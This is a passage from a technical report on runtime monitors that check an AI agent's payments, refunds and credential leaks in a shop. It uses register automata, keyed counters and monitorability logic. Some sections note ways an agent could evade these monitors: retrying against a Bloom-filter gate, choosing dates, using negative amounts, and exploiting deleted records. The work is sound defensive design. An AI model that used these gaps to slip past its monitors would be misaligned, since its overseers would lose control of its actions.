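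A developer could try to avoid arithmetic by entering every possible amount as a constant and giving every running total its own state. One recipient has 50,001 permitted totals, counted in cents. With two recipients, the automaton needs a state for each combination of totals, or about 2.5 billion states, and the shop can pay any number of recipients.

Ray's solution, the keyed-counter register automaton, has states and a fixed number of registers, as before, plus a counter for every key. A key is a value or a combination of values, such as a recipient and a day. Each counter holds a whole number and starts at zero. Guards can test both registers and counters, and updates can change them.

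For recipient-cap, the key is the recipient *k* together with the day *d*. When the agent proposes to transfer an amount *v*, the guard tests whether spent(*k*, *d*) + *v* ≤ cap. If so, the update adds *v* to the counter. Otherwise the automaton enters the violation state. Suppose the shop raises its cap to €1,000 and the agent makes three transfers to courier-18 on 5 October:

| Transfer | Counter before | Test | Result |
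|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | 0 | 400 ≤ 1,000 | Counter becomes 400 |
| €500 | 400 | 900 ≤ 1,000 | Counter becomes 900 |
| €200 | 900 | 1,100 > 1,000 | Violation |

If the monitor is a gate, it blocks the last transfer and the counter stays at 900, so the agent can still send €100 that day. A transfer to courier-25, or to courier-18 on 6 October, has its own counter. The monitor doesn't have to reset the counters at midnight, because the date is part of the key.

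The calculation depends on two inputs that an agent should not control. Ray requires a trusted clock to supply the day, since an agent that chose the date could record one day's payments under several dates. Amounts must also be zero or more, because a transfer of −€300 would lower the total and make room for another payment.

An automaton with keyed counters no longer has a fixed amount of memory. It needs a new counter for each recipient and day, so its storage grows in proportion to the number of keys. Finding the right counter is still fast, because the number of comparisons in a sorted index grows with the logarithm of the number of keys. A million keys need about 20 comparisons. An implementation can delete the counters for past days if its clock never runs backwards.

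In exchange, the same device covers the policies that need a growing store:

- Single-refund is a cap of one refund per transaction.
- For refund-account, the key is an order and an account. A payment adds one to the counter, and a refund requires the counter to be at least one.
- For secret-leak, the key is the credential. Reading it adds one, and every value that the extractor finds in an outgoing message must have a counter at zero.

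Ray acknowledges that neither counters nor separate monitoring for each key is new. The preprint contributes a restricted class of these policies that an algorithm can analyse before deployment. In this class, counters only go up. Ray supports this contribution with proofs and a program that exhaustively checks small cases, with caps up to three and traces up to five events. The preprint's experiments test language models as judges of risky actions and do not measure the speed of a keyed-counter monitor.

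### TOPL, an early tool

Grigore and colleagues built one of the early runtime verification tools based on register automata. It checks Java programs against rules written in TOPL, the Temporal Object Property Language. A running Java program can create any number of objects, each with its own identity, so the same problem arises as with a monitor that tracks order numbers.

A TOPL rule describes a violation. An uppercase letter in an event pattern stores a value, and the same letter in lowercase matches only the stored value. An exclamation mark before the lowercase letter matches any other value, and an asterisk matches anything. Adapted to the shop's events, the same-customer policy takes two transitions:

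1. `authenticate(C)` leads from the start state to a state called "serving".
2. `read_order(*, !c)` leads from "serving" to the error state.

TOPL skips events that match no transition, so the programmer doesn't have to list them. Here it skips a second authentication, and the monitor keeps the first customer. Adding a transition on `authenticate(C)` from "serving" back to itself makes the monitor store the latest customer instead.

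TOPL lets two registers hold the same value, whereas the automata of Kaminski and Francez do not. Grigore and colleagues prove that this and TOPL's other conveniences add no expressive power. However, their construction for removing them needs (2*m*)ᵐ copies of each state for an automaton with *m* registers, or 216 copies for three registers. The tool therefore runs TOPL automata directly.

Some rules require the tool to follow several possibilities at once. In Java, an iterator is an object that steps through a collection, and if one iterator modifies the collection, the program must stop using the others. Any pair of iterators might break this rule, so the tool keeps a set of active configurations for different pairs. Each configuration has a fixed number of registers, but the number of configurations has no limit. The user can cap this number to save time. The monitor may then miss violations,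 but every violation it reports is still real. Grigore and colleagues call this trading soundness for efficiency, using "soundness" for catching every violation, which this report defined earlier as completeness.

Overwriting a register during the run lets a monitor follow data through a program. Suppose text from a web form must not reach a sensitive function until the program has cleaned it. The program may join the text to other text many times, creating a new object each time. A TOPL automaton can replace the stored object with the new one at every step, so it can follow a chain of any length. Grigore and colleagues point out that JavaMOP and Tracematches, two tools that split the trace by value and check each part separately, could not express such rules.

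The team measured the monitoring overhead on DaCapo, a collection of Java test programs. The table shows running times in seconds for one rule, which forbids advancing an iterator after its collection has changed.

| Program | Unmonitored | At most 3 configurations | At most 10 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunflow | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| eclipse | 17.4 | 30.9 | 41.7 |
| avrora | 8.1 | 163.3 | 323.1 |
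| xalan | 1.5 | 425.0 | 360.9 |

Grigore and colleagues emphasise eclipse, where monitoring multiplied the running time by an average of about 1.5 over four rules with the lower limit and 1.6 with the higher one. They argue that ratios mean little for programs that finish almost at once. That is a fair reason to discount xalan but not avrora, which ran for eight seconds without monitoring and took 40 times as long with ten configurations. The tool was not optimised, and Java programs can advance iterators millions of times. An agent that makes a tool call every few seconds produces far fewer events, so monitoring is unlikely to slow it this much.

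While checking rules on Tomcat, a web server, the tool also exposed a previously unknown concurrency bug in DaCapo's own code.

Support for data later became common in runtime verification. Aceto and colleagues cite a survey in which 13 of 20 tools accepted data in their specifications, but they argue that the theory had lagged behind the tools. Their logic for data-dependent policies corresponds closely to register automata extended with guessing, the ability to store a value that has not yet appeared in the trace.

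## Deterministic and nondeterministic monitors

The same-customer automaton needs only one register, but the complete single-refund monitor described earlier stores every refunded transaction. Whether a fixed number of registers is enough for single-refund depends on whether the automaton has to be deterministic.

Unlike a deterministic monitor, a nondeterministic monitor may have several possible next configurations for the same event, so one trace can produce many runs. The monitor reports a violation if any run reaches the violation state.

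In everyday use, "nondeterministic" means that a program may give different results on the same input. Software testers call a test flaky if it does this. *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2016) cites a report that flaky tests caused about 4.56% of the test failures in one system at Google. A nondeterministic automaton always gives the same verdict on the same trace, because it reports a violation exactly when some run on the trace reaches the violation state. A language model that judges traces, however, may well give different answers about the same trace.

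### No deterministic register automaton checks single-refund

Suppose a deterministic automaton with *k* registers is sound and complete for violations of single-refund. The following argument shows that it can't exist:

1. Let the agent refund *k* + 1 different transactions, once each. The trace complies so far, so the monitor has reported nothing.
2. The registers hold at most *k* values, so at least one refunded transaction is in none of them. Call it *a*.
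3. Let *b* be a transaction that has not appeared in the trace and is not in a register either. Refunding *a* next would be a violation, and refunding *b* would not.
4. A guard can only compare the new value with the registers. Neither *a* nor *b* equals any of them, so every guard gives the same result for both, and the monitor takes the same transition.
5. If that transition stores the new value, the two configurations now differ only in having *a* where the other has *b*. Let the same events follow in both cases, none of them containing *a* or *b*. Every later comparison then also has the same result.

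The monitor therefore reports a violation in both cases, which raises a false alarm about *b*, or in neither, which misses the second refund of *a*. Step 5 rules out a monitor that waits for more events before it decides.

Take an automaton with two registers that keeps the latest two refunds. After refunds of T901, T902 and T903, it holds T902 and T903:

| | Refund T901 again | Refund T904 |
|---|---|---|
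| Equal to register 1 (T902)? | No | No |
| Equal to register 2 (T903)? | No | No |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

Choosing different values to keep doesn't help, because two registers can't hold all three. Adding registers only postpones the failure. A monitor with *k* registers can handle *k* + 1 refunds, since it doesn't have to store the last one, but it fails at *k* + 2. *Automata over Infinite Alphabets* (Murawski and Tzevelekos, 2015) gives the same limit for automata that accept sequences of different values.

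The proof does not apply to an ordinary program with a growing store, although such a program is deterministic too.

### One register is enough with several runs

A nondeterministic automaton can check single-refund with one register, *r*. Bojańczyk (2025), in *Slightly Infinite Sets*, describes an automaton of this kind for sequences in which some value appears twice. Adapted to the shop, it has these transitions:

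| State | Event | Guard | Update | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watching | refund(*t*) | none | none | watching |
| watching | refund(*t*) | none | *r* := *t* | holding |
| holding | refund(*t*) | *t* ≠ *r* | none | holding |
| holding | refund(*t*) | *t* = *r* | none | violation |

The first two rows apply to the same event, so at each refund a run in the watching state can either ignore the transaction or store it. Here are all the configurations that the automaton can reach on a trace with one double refund:

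| Event | Possible configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| refund(T901) | watching; holding T901 |
| refund(T902) | watching; holding T901; holding T902 |
| refund(T901) | watching; holding T901; holding T902; violation |

The run that stored T901 at the first event reaches the violation state at the third. The monitor is complete because, for every double refund, some run stores the transaction at its first refund. It is sound because a run reaches the violation state only if the stored transaction appears again.

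The same construction works for secret-leak. Assume the extractor produces one event, sent(*v*), for each value it finds in an outgoing message. At each read_credential event, a run either ignores the credential or stores it. A run that has stored a credential moves to the violation state when a sent event contains the same value. No deterministic register automaton can do this, because after reading *k* + 1 different credentials, an automaton with *k* registers no longer stores at least one of them and can't distinguish that credential from a harmless string.

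Whether a deterministic monitor is enough depends on the number of secrets. Aceto and colleagues use the example of a server whose first token is its own and must never appear again. A deterministic monitor can check this with one register, because the token's position determines which value to store.

Nondeterminism detects double refunds, but it does not let the automaton recognise traces without any. For a deterministic automaton, the two tasks are equally hard, because a developer can exchange the accepting and rejecting states. Bojańczyk proves that for nondeterministic automata they differ:

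1. Suppose an automaton with *k* registers accepts exactly the sequences in which all values are different. Take such a sequence with 2*n* values, where *n* is greater than *k*.
2. Stop an accepting run in the middle. Some value *a* from the first half is in no register, and neither is some value *b* from the second half.
3. Replace *b* with *a* in the second half. The registers contain neither, so the rest of the run still works and the automaton accepts the new sequence.
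4. The new sequence contains *a* twice, so the automaton should have rejected it.

### Guessing a value before it appears

Refund-account is harder to monitor because a violation depends on the absence of an earlier payment. If a refund for W7731 goes to card-9040, the monitor has to establish that card-9040 never paid for W7731. A run that stores one earlier payment has no record of the others.

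To see that several runs are not enough, suppose a nondeterministic monitor has *k* registers and can store only values it has read. Let *k* + 1 people each pay part of order W7731 with their own card, and let the agent then refund a card that has never appeared. Some run must report this violation, perhaps after later events that contain no card numbers. Just before the refund, that run's registers lack at least one of the paying cards, and they also lack the new card because the monitor has not read it yet. The run would therefore take the same transitions if the refund went to the missing paying card, and the monitor would report a proper refund as a violation.

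A monitor with guessing avoids this problem because it can store the card number before the card appears. The refund-account monitor uses two registers and works as follows:

1. Before the first event, a run guesses an order and an account, and stores them.
2. If a payment contains exactly this order and this account, the run stops without a verdict, because the refund would be proper.
3. If a refund contains exactly this order and this account, and the run has not stopped, it reports a violation.

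Suppose card-5512 pays for W7731, card-9040 pays for W8802, and the agent refunds W7731 to card-9040. The run that guessed W7731 and card-5512 stops at the first payment. The run that guessed W7731 and card-9040 continues through both payments and reports the refund. Because the definition allows every guess, one run always has the right pair.

The monitor doesn't have to guess for some versions of the policy. If every order is paid for with exactly one card, a run can store the order and card from the payment event and wait for a refund of the same order to a different card. But if the agent refunds an order that nobody has paid for, the run has no payment event to start from, so the monitor has to guess.

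Another approach is to record the history of a trace, meaning all data values seen so far. Tzevelekos and others have developed a logic for systems that do this. These systems generalise fresh-register automata. A history shows whether a value is new, but in the shop this is the wrong test for both refund policies. Transaction T901 is already in the history when the agent first refunds it, because the payment event contained it. A monitor that receives only the refund events would avoid this problem. For refund-account, the history contains both W7731 and card-9040 but does not record whether they occurred in the same payment. The history also grows with the trace, so it does not save memory.

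### Branches that must all agree

The nondeterministic monitors above give a verdict if any run reaches it. Aceto and colleagues write this choice as a parallel OR, ⊕, which splits the monitor into two branches, each with its own copy of the registers. The branches read the same events independently, and a positive verdict from either is enough. The model also has a parallel AND, ⊗, which requires a positive verdict from both branches. The combination of the two operators is called alternation in automata theory.

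An AND is useful when a monitor has to check every value in a list of unknown length. Suppose the shop processes refunds in batches, each ending with a close_batch event, and wants a positive verdict if no transaction occurs twice in a batch. At each refund, the monitor splits into two branches, and both must succeed:

- One branch stores the transaction. It fails if the same transaction appears again before the batch closes, and succeeds at close_batch.
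- The other branch stores nothing and continues with the next event, where it splits again if that event is a refund. It also succeeds at close_batch.

For the batch T901, T902, T903, the monitor uses a separate branch to watch for each transaction. If T902 appears again, its branch fails, and so does the whole monitor. Each branch needs only one register, but the number of branches grows with the size of the batch. Bojańczyk's argument shows that OR branches alone can't check for repeats in this way, even with guessing.

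Because a monitor's verdict is final, the set of finite traces it accepts must include every extension of each trace in the set. Aceto and colleagues prove that, among sets with this property, their monitors accept exactly those that alternating register automata with guessing accept. Likewise, monitors without ANDs match automata without alternation, and monitors that can store only values they have read match automata without guessing.

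These restricted classes are not equally powerful, so each restriction excludes some policies. The first four rows of this table form a hierarchy in which each class can do everything the one above it can:

| Monitor class | New ability | Example that the row above cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One run with a fixed number of registers | |
| OR branches | Several runs, one of which must reach the verdict | Report a violation of single-refund or secret-leak |
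| OR branches and guessing | Storing a value before it appears | Report a violation of refund-account |
| OR and AND branches with guessing | Requiring several branches to agree | Confirm that a closed batch has no repeated refund |
| Program with unlimited memory | Storing and rereading whole lists | Confirm that every refund in a closed batch is on an earlier approval list |

Same-customer belongs in the first row. Recipient-cap fits none of the first four rows because it needs arithmetic. The last example adapts a property that Aceto and colleagues use to show the limits of their monitors. A sequence of two blocks has this property if every value in the second block also occurs in the first. A program can check this by saving the first block and looking up each later value in it, but Aceto and colleagues prove that no monitor in their model can confirm the property when the blocks can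 be arbitrarily long.

The hierarchy also invalidates a theorem in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018), a paper about monitors that enforce rules by suppressing forbidden actions. The theorem concerned a restricted form of rule. Aceto and colleagues believed it was a normal form, meaning that they could rewrite any rule in the relevant part of their logic that way. The restricted form corresponds to deterministic monitors, which are strictly weaker than nondeterministic ones when events contain data. Single-refund shows why the rewriting can fail, because its rule is easy to state but has no deterministic equivalent with a fixed number of registers. The 2025 paper, which shares three of the 2018 paper's four authors, suggests that the correction may lead to changes in the corresponding tool.

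### Finite sets of values

A nondeterministic monitor can be rewritten as a deterministic one when the set of possible events is finite. The standard method, the subset construction, builds a deterministic monitor whose current state records the set of states the nondeterministic one could be in. If the original has *n* states, the new monitor has at most 2ⁿ, so it is also finite.

For example, suppose the shop has only ten transactions, all known in advance. The nondeterministic monitor for single-refund then needs no registers, only 12 states: watching, violation, and one holding state for each transaction. A deterministic monitor has to track which of the ten the agent has already refunded, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus one for violation. Each additional transaction roughly doubles the number of states, and if the number of transactions is unlimited, the monitor would need infinitely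 many. A register automaton can't store the set of refunded transactions in its registers either, because the set can contain more values than the automaton has registers.

Aceto and colleagues (2016) measure a monitor by the length of its written description instead of its number of states. They prove that every monitor over a finite set of actions has a deterministic equivalent of at most doubly exponential size, and that no general method can do better. Doubly exponential growth has the form 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5.

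Parallel branches can make the converted monitor even larger. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) show in *The Cost of Monitoring Alone* that removing parallel ANDs and ORs can increase a monitor's size doubly exponentially, and that making the result deterministic brings the total increase to a triple exponential. They prove that both bounds are tight. For finite sets of actions, then, branches make monitors shorter to write without letting them check anything new, but when actions carry data, branches let monitors check properties they otherwise couldn't.

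### Running a nondeterministic monitor

A computer does not have to guess which run will succeed. It can follow all of them:

1. Start with a set that contains only the initial configuration.
2. For each event, apply every possible transition to every configuration in the set.
3. Put the results in a new set and remove duplicates.
4. Report a violation if the new set contains the violation state.

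This program is deterministic in both senses. It has one next set for each event, and it gives the same verdict every time it reads the same trace. However, its memory is no longer fixed.

Suppose the monitor has *q* states and *k* registers and does not guess, and the trace has contained *n* different values. Each register has *n* + 1 possibilities, because it is either empty or holds one of the *n* values. The set can therefore contain at most *q*(*n* + 1)ᵏ configurations. With three states, one register and a million transactions, the limit is about three million. The single-refund monitor reaches 1,000,001 configurations before any violation, with one in the watching state and one in the holding state for each transaction. With three states and two registers, the limit reaches about three million after only 1,000 values.

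As Aceto and colleagues noted in 2016, tracking all the configurations can slow down the monitored system considerably. For single-refund, though, the program doesn't need to go through a million configurations at each event. Only the one that holds the new transaction can reach the violation state, and an index can find it with a single lookup. The resulting program keeps a set of refunded transactions and checks for repeats, which is probably what a developer would have written anyway. The set can hold many transactions because the one-register limit applies to each run, not to the program that follows all the runs.

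A run can guess any order and account, so there are infinitely many possible configurations. The program doesn't have to store them all, because payments only eliminate guesses. It stores the order and account of each payment and treats every other pair as still possible. When the agent proposes a refund, the program looks up the refund's order and account among the stored pairs and reports a violation if they are missing.

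AND branches can require keeping track of much more. A program that follows both AND and OR branches has to keep every combination of branches that could still succeed together. With *N* possible configurations, there can be up to 2ᴺ combinations.

### Saving memory by accepting errors

A million 128-bit transaction identifiers take up 16 MB, not counting the index. A Bloom filter needs much less space but can wrongly report that an identifier has been added. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. To add an identifier, the program computes several hashes of it and sets the bit that each hash points to. To check an identifier, it computes the same hashes and looks at those bits. If any of them is zero, the program has never added the identifier. If all are one, it probably has, but other identifiers may have set the same bits.

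For *n* identifiers and an error rate *p*, the filter needs about −*n* ln *p* / (ln 2)² bits. With a million identifiers and *p* = 1%, that is 9.6 million bits, or about 1.2 MB, and the best number of hashes is seven. The only possible errors are false positives, in which the filter matches a value that the program has not added.

The filter's mistakes are false matches, which cause false alarms for single-refund and secret-leak. The error rate is far below 1% while the filter is mostly empty and reaches 1% only at the end, so the first million refunds would cause roughly 1,700 false alarms.

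For refund-account, the filter contains the order and account of every payment, so a false match hides a violation. When the filter is full, this happens for about one wrong refund in 100. An agent that can keep trying would get past such a gate. If it proposes refunds to 100 different wrong accounts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

A program can also save memory by deleting old values. This causes the opposite error, because the monitor then treats a value it has seen as new:

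| Policy | Bloom filter | Deleting old values |
|---|---|---|
| single-refund | False alarm | Missed violation |
| secret-leak | False alarm | Missed violation |
| refund-account | Missed violation | False alarm |

If the monitor deletes its record of T901 after a month, the agent can refund it again without triggering an alarm. If it deletes its record that card-5512 paid for W7731, it reports a proper refund to that card as a violation.

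The monitor can safely delete an old value when some other rule makes it irrelevant. For example, if the payment service rejects every refund more than 180 days after the payment, the monitor can delete older transactions and payments without changing any useful verdict. It can also delete a credential once the partner site has revoked it, provided the shop no longer needs to keep it out of messages.

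For a shop with a million refunds, neither method justifies its errors, because exact storage takes only 16 MB of memory. Storing the 64-bit tags described earlier would halve that with almost no risk of a mistake. A Bloom filter is more useful at a billion identifiers, where exact storage takes 16 GB and the filter about 1.2 GB. Even then, it suits single-refund better than refund-account. The monitor can check each suspected repeat refund against the shop's database before it raises an alarm, but the filter's errors under refund-account are missed violations, which leave the monitor with no suspected violation to check.

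## Which policies can be settled from a partial trace

A larger memory lets a monitor check more policies, but it doesn't help when the verdict depends on future events. Suppose the shop adds a policy that every payment must eventually get a confirmation message. As with the refund confirmations above, a missing message is not yet a violation. Even after the message arrives, the monitor can't conclude that the policy holds, because the agent may take another payment later and never confirm it.

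The same is true after any finite trace, so this policy has neither good nor bad prefixes, and a sound monitor can never give a verdict on it. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, makes the same point about the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, since only an infinitely long observation could show that the answer never comes.

Some policies about values also cannot be settled from any partial trace. Suppose the shop can issue an unlimited number of discount codes, and the policy requires that at least one possible code never appear in the trace. After any finite number of events, only finitely many codes have appeared. The agent could then send the same code forever, which would satisfy the policy, or work through the remaining codes so that each eventually appears, which would violate it. By contrast, a monitor can detect a violation of a ban on one particular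 code as soon as that code appears.

### Degrees of monitorability

A policy is monitorable if a monitor can reach verdicts about it, but researchers disagree about how many verdicts it must be able to reach. In their 2019 guide, Aceto and colleagues treat monitorability as a scale. They always require soundness, and the fewer further guarantees a developer demands, the more policies qualify. Here is the scale for traces that may continue forever:

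| Guarantee | Example | What a monitor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complete in both directions | The first event is an authentication. | Either verdict, at the first event |
| Complete for violations | single-refund | Every double refund |
| Complete for satisfactions | The agent eventually authenticates a customer. | The authentication, when it happens |
| A verdict always remains possible | The agent leaks no credential and eventually sends a closing message. | A leak, but not a missing closing message |
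| A verdict is possible on some traces | The first event is an authentication, and every payment eventually gets a confirmation. | A wrong first event, and nothing after a correct one |
| No verdict is possible | Every payment eventually gets a confirmation. | Nothing |

In the fifth row, a correct first event is an "ugly prefix", meaning that no finite continuation leads to a verdict. The developer can switch the monitor off at that point without losing any verdicts.

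If a rule concerns only a finite set of event types, a program can find such dead ends before deployment. It builds the monitor as a finite-state machine and looks for an inconclusive state from which no path leads to a verdict. Building the machine can take memory that is doubly exponential in the length of the rule, but Bauer proves that another method needs only polynomial memory.

### Deadlines

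Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) point out that people who write "eventually" in a specification usually have a time limit in mind, even if they haven't chosen a number. Suppose the shop settles on ten minutes. Once ten minutes have passed without a confirmation, no later message can satisfy the policy, so the trace up to that point is a bad prefix.

This reasoning assumes that time eventually passes any deadline. If infinitely many events could happen within the ten minutes, the trace would never reach the deadline. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) therefore defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Under that condition, a rule with a deadline behaves much like a safety policy, but the same rule without a deadline does not.

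A monitor that runs only when an event arrives can still miss the deadline. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, shows that a monitor may have to draw a conclusion from silence, which requires timeouts or some other way to react to the clock. In the shop, the difference might look like this:

| Time | Event | Monitor without a timer | Monitor with a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
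| 14:00 | payment(T901) | Stores T901 and the time | Also sets a timer for 14:10 |
| 14:10 | none | Does nothing | Reports a violation |
| 16:30 | read_order(W8802, c311) | Reports the violation 140 minutes late | Has already reported it |

If the agent crashes at 14:05 and produces no more events, the monitor without a timer never reports anything.

Register automata can't compare times, but a separate timer can track the deadlines. Ten minutes after each payment, it adds an event such as timeout(T901) to the trace. The policy then needs only equality tests, because a violation is a payment followed by a timeout for the same transaction with no confirmation in between. A nondeterministic monitor can check this with one register, much as it checks single-refund. The timer still has to store every pending payment, so the system as a whole saves no memory.

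### End-of-session events

If the shop doesn't mind how long the confirmation takes, it can require one before the session ends. The recorder adds an end event when the session closes. If a payment has no confirmation by then, the monitor reports a violation. Otherwise, it reports that the session complied. After the end event, the monitor can also give a positive verdict on a policy such as same-customer, because no further read can follow.

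The end event has to mark the actual end of the session. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, warn against treating the observed finite part of a run as a completed trace. Suppose the shop's logging software starts a new file every hour and puts an end event at the bottom of each one. A payment at 13:58 with a confirmation at 14:01 would then count as a violation. If the agent crashes and no end event arrives, the recorder can close the session after an hour of inactivity and refuse any later events for it.

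If a trace may stop at any point without a marker, almost no policy is completely monitorable, as Aceto and colleagues prove in the 2019 guide. The trace may stop before the first event, so a monitor that is complete in both directions would have to classify the empty trace without reading anything. Because its verdict is final, the same verdict would have to apply to every longer trace. The only policies left are those that every trace satisfies or that every trace violates.

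Neither repair helps with the discount codes. Only finitely many codes can be used before a session ends or before a deadline measured in events, so at least one is always left unused and the policy becomes trivially true.

### A logic for policies about values

Aceto and colleagues (2025) express policies as formulas of a logic to find out which ones a monitor can settle. They reduce each event to a single data value, because extra values can encode the event types. The star ⋆ stands for the next event's value, and a condition *b* consists of equality tests, possibly combined with "not" and "and".

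| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨*b*⟩φ | The next event matches *b*, and the rest of the trace satisfies φ. |
| [*b*]φ | If the next event matches *b*, the rest of the trace satisfies φ. |
| ∃*x*.φ | φ holds for some value *x*. |
| ∀*x*.φ | φ holds for all values *x*. |
| min *X*.φ | φ holds, where *X* inside φ means "start φ again from here". The number of restarts must be finite. |
| max *X*.φ | The same, but φ may restart forever. |

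The last two operators, the least and greatest fixed points, provide recursion. The logic also has "and" (∧), "or" (∨), true (tt) and false (ff).

The following formula describes a leak in which the first value of the trace appears again later:

∃*x*.⟨*x* = ⋆⟩ min *X*.(⟨*x* = ⋆⟩tt ∨ ⟨*x* ≠ ⋆⟩*X*)

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∃*x*. | There is a value *x* such that |
| ⟨*x* = ⋆⟩ | the first event has the value *x*, and after it |
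| min *X*.( | a search called *X* begins, which must end after finitely many restarts: |
| ⟨*x* = ⋆⟩tt | either the next value is *x*, and the formula is true, |
| ∨ | or |
| ⟨*x* ≠ ⋆⟩*X*) | the next value is not *x*, and the search restarts after it. |

In the trace key-4f9a, W7731, key-4f9a, only *x* = key-4f9a passes the test on the first event. The search then reads W7731, which differs from *x*, and restarts. The third value equals *x*, so the formula is true. Because the formula describes the breach, a monitor that reports it as satisfied is raising an alarm.

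If the formula used max instead of min, every trace would satisfy it, because a search that may restart forever succeeds even if *x* never appears again.

### Verdicts in both directions

Some policies always get a verdict, whether or not the agent complies. For example, if a trace records only the owner of each order the agent reads, two events settle the policy "the first two reads concern the same customer", written ∃*x*.⟨*x* = ⋆⟩⟨*x* = ⋆⟩tt.

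Aceto and colleagues prove that this example is typical. Among policies that give the same verdict after a consistent renaming of values, a monitor can be complete in both directions exactly when some formula without min and max expresses the policy. A formula without recursion looks at a fixed number of events, so a monitor can always settle it. The other half of the theorem is more surprising, because a policy might conceivably always get a verdict without any fixed limit on how long that takes. An argument about patterns shows why this can't happen:

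1. Renaming doesn't matter, so a prefix counts only through its pattern of equal and different values. Three values can form just five patterns: all equal, all different, or one of three possible pairs equal.
2. Suppose that, at every length, some pattern is still undecided. Each pattern has only finitely many extensions by one event, so at least one of them must itself have undecided extensions of every length.
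3. Choosing such an extension again and again builds an infinite trace that never gets a verdict, which contradicts the assumption that every trace gets one.

There is therefore a number *N* such that the first *N* events of any trace settle its verdict, and a formula without recursion can list the complying patterns of length *N*.

The theorem depends on equality being the only comparison. Suppose an agent logs how many attempts it has left, and this whole number must fall with every event until a "done" marker appears. If the first number is 5, at most five more numbers can follow before the marker or a violation. Every trace gets a verdict, but the agent can start with any number, so no single limit on the number of events needed for a verdict covers all traces.

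None of the shop's five policies is in this class, because none has a good prefix. But if the shop stopped every session after 200 events, a monitor could settle any policy about a single session by the last event.

### One kind of verdict

Most useful policies need recursion, so a monitor can at best detect every satisfaction or every violation, but not both. Aceto and colleagues identify a fragment of the logic for which a monitor can detect every satisfaction. This satisfaction fragment uses tt, ⟨*b*⟩, ∃, "or", "and" and min. Whenever a trace satisfies one of these formulas, finitely many facts prove it: one value for each ∃, one true side for each "or", and a finite number of restarts for each min.

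The monitor searches for that evidence. A program can build the monitor by translating the formula piece by piece. An ∃ becomes a guess, ⟨*b*⟩ becomes a test on the next event, "or" and "and" become parallel branches, and min becomes a loop. The result is a register monitor with the guessing and branching described earlier.

The violation fragment is the dual of the satisfaction fragment and contains ff, [*b*], ∀, "and", "or" and max. A monitor can detect every violation of these formulas, because a single value is enough to refute a "for all". For single-refund, the developer can use the satisfaction fragment to write "some transaction appears in two refunds" or the violation fragment to write "for all transactions, no second refund follows the first". Both formulas lead to the same alarms.

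The two policies at the start of this section fit neither fragment as written. Eventual confirmation needs max because payments may go on forever, and min because the confirmation must eventually come. The discount-code policy combines ∃, from the satisfaction fragment, with max, from the violation fragment. Mixing operators from the two fragments suggests that a policy is unmonitorable but does not prove it, as the next example shows.

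### A payment batch

The shop pays its couriers in batches. A manager first approves a list of accounts, and the agent then makes the payments. Every account in the payment block must appear in the approved block:

| Event | Block |
|---|---|
| approve(A1), approve(A2), approve(A3) | Approved accounts |
| close_approvals | Marker |
| pay(A2), pay(A1) | Payments |
| close_payments | Marker |

Suppose the accounting system waits for a positive verdict before it books the batch. The batch above passes at close_payments. An additional payment to A7 would make it fail.

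This is the earlier example of a policy that a program with a stored list can confirm but a register monitor can't. Aceto and colleagues prove that no formula in the satisfaction fragment expresses it either. Even with guessing and parallel branches, a register monitor can keep only a bounded number of accounts after close_approvals, but it may have to compare any number of accounts in the payment block with the approved ones.

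The limit applies only to the positive verdict. A register monitor can detect a breach by guessing the unapproved account, as it does for refund-account, but confirming that the batch complies requires checking every payment.

### Guarded "for all"

The obvious formula for the batch contains "for all accounts", which looks hopeless for a positive verdict because there are infinitely many accounts to check. "Every account eventually receives a payment" really is hopeless, since any finite trace leaves some accounts unpaid. The batch policy differs because close_payments limits which accounts matter. Aceto and colleagues use two smaller formulas to express this:

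- The guard γ(*x*) means that both blocks have closed and *x* does not appear in the payment block.
- The check ψ(*x*) means that *x* appears in the approved block.

The full formula is ∃*x*.γ(*x*) ∧ ∀*x*.(γ(*x*) ∨ ψ(*x*)). Its first half ensures that both blocks close. Its second half requires every account either to be absent from the payments or to have approval. For the example batch with the extra payment to A7, the accounts come out as follows:

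| Account | Guard: not paid | Check: approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | False | True | Passes |
| A3 | True | True | Passes |
| A7 | False | False | Fails |
| Any account not in the trace | True | False | Passes |

The last row covers infinitely many accounts. They all behave alike, so the monitor can test one stand-in for the whole group and then check the accounts in the payment block individually. The monitor can finish this finite set of checks at close_payments.

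The guarded fragment allows "for all" only with a guard of this kind. Whenever a trace satisfies a formula in the fragment, it has a good prefix that a program can detect. Aceto and colleagues also prove that the fragment is maximal among formulas without greatest fixed points, which means that if a monitor can detect every satisfaction of such a formula, the fragment contains an equivalent formula.

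The proof gives a method for adding the guards. To rewrite "for all *x*, ψ(*x*)", it builds a guard from ψ by requiring that *x* not occur in the part of the trace used to evaluate ψ. If ψ holds for one absent value after a finite prefix, it holds for every other absent value, so only the values that did occur need separate checks. When the original formula is monitorable for satisfactions, adding guards leaves its meaning unchanged. Otherwise, the new formula is satisfied by exactly the traces on which a positive verdict is possible. No such traces exist for "every account eventually receives a payment".

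### Optimal monitors

When no monitor can be complete, a developer can still ask for the best possible one. A monitor is optimal for violations if it reports every violation that any sound monitor could report, and optimal for satisfactions if it does the same for satisfactions. For the earlier policy that the agent leaks no credential and eventually sends a closing message, a monitor that is optimal for violations reports every leak. It does not report a missing closing message, because no finite trace proves that the message will never come. For eventual confirmation, the optimal monitor never reports anything.

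An optimal monitor must also reason about the policy as a whole. For example, no finite trace can settle the clause "every payment eventually gets a confirmation" or the clause "some payment never gets one", but one of them must be true, so a policy that accepts either holds before the first event. A monitor that evaluates the clauses separately and combines the results would miss this. Amjad and colleagues use similar pairs to explain why inconclusive results for both sides of an "or" do not determine the result for the whole.

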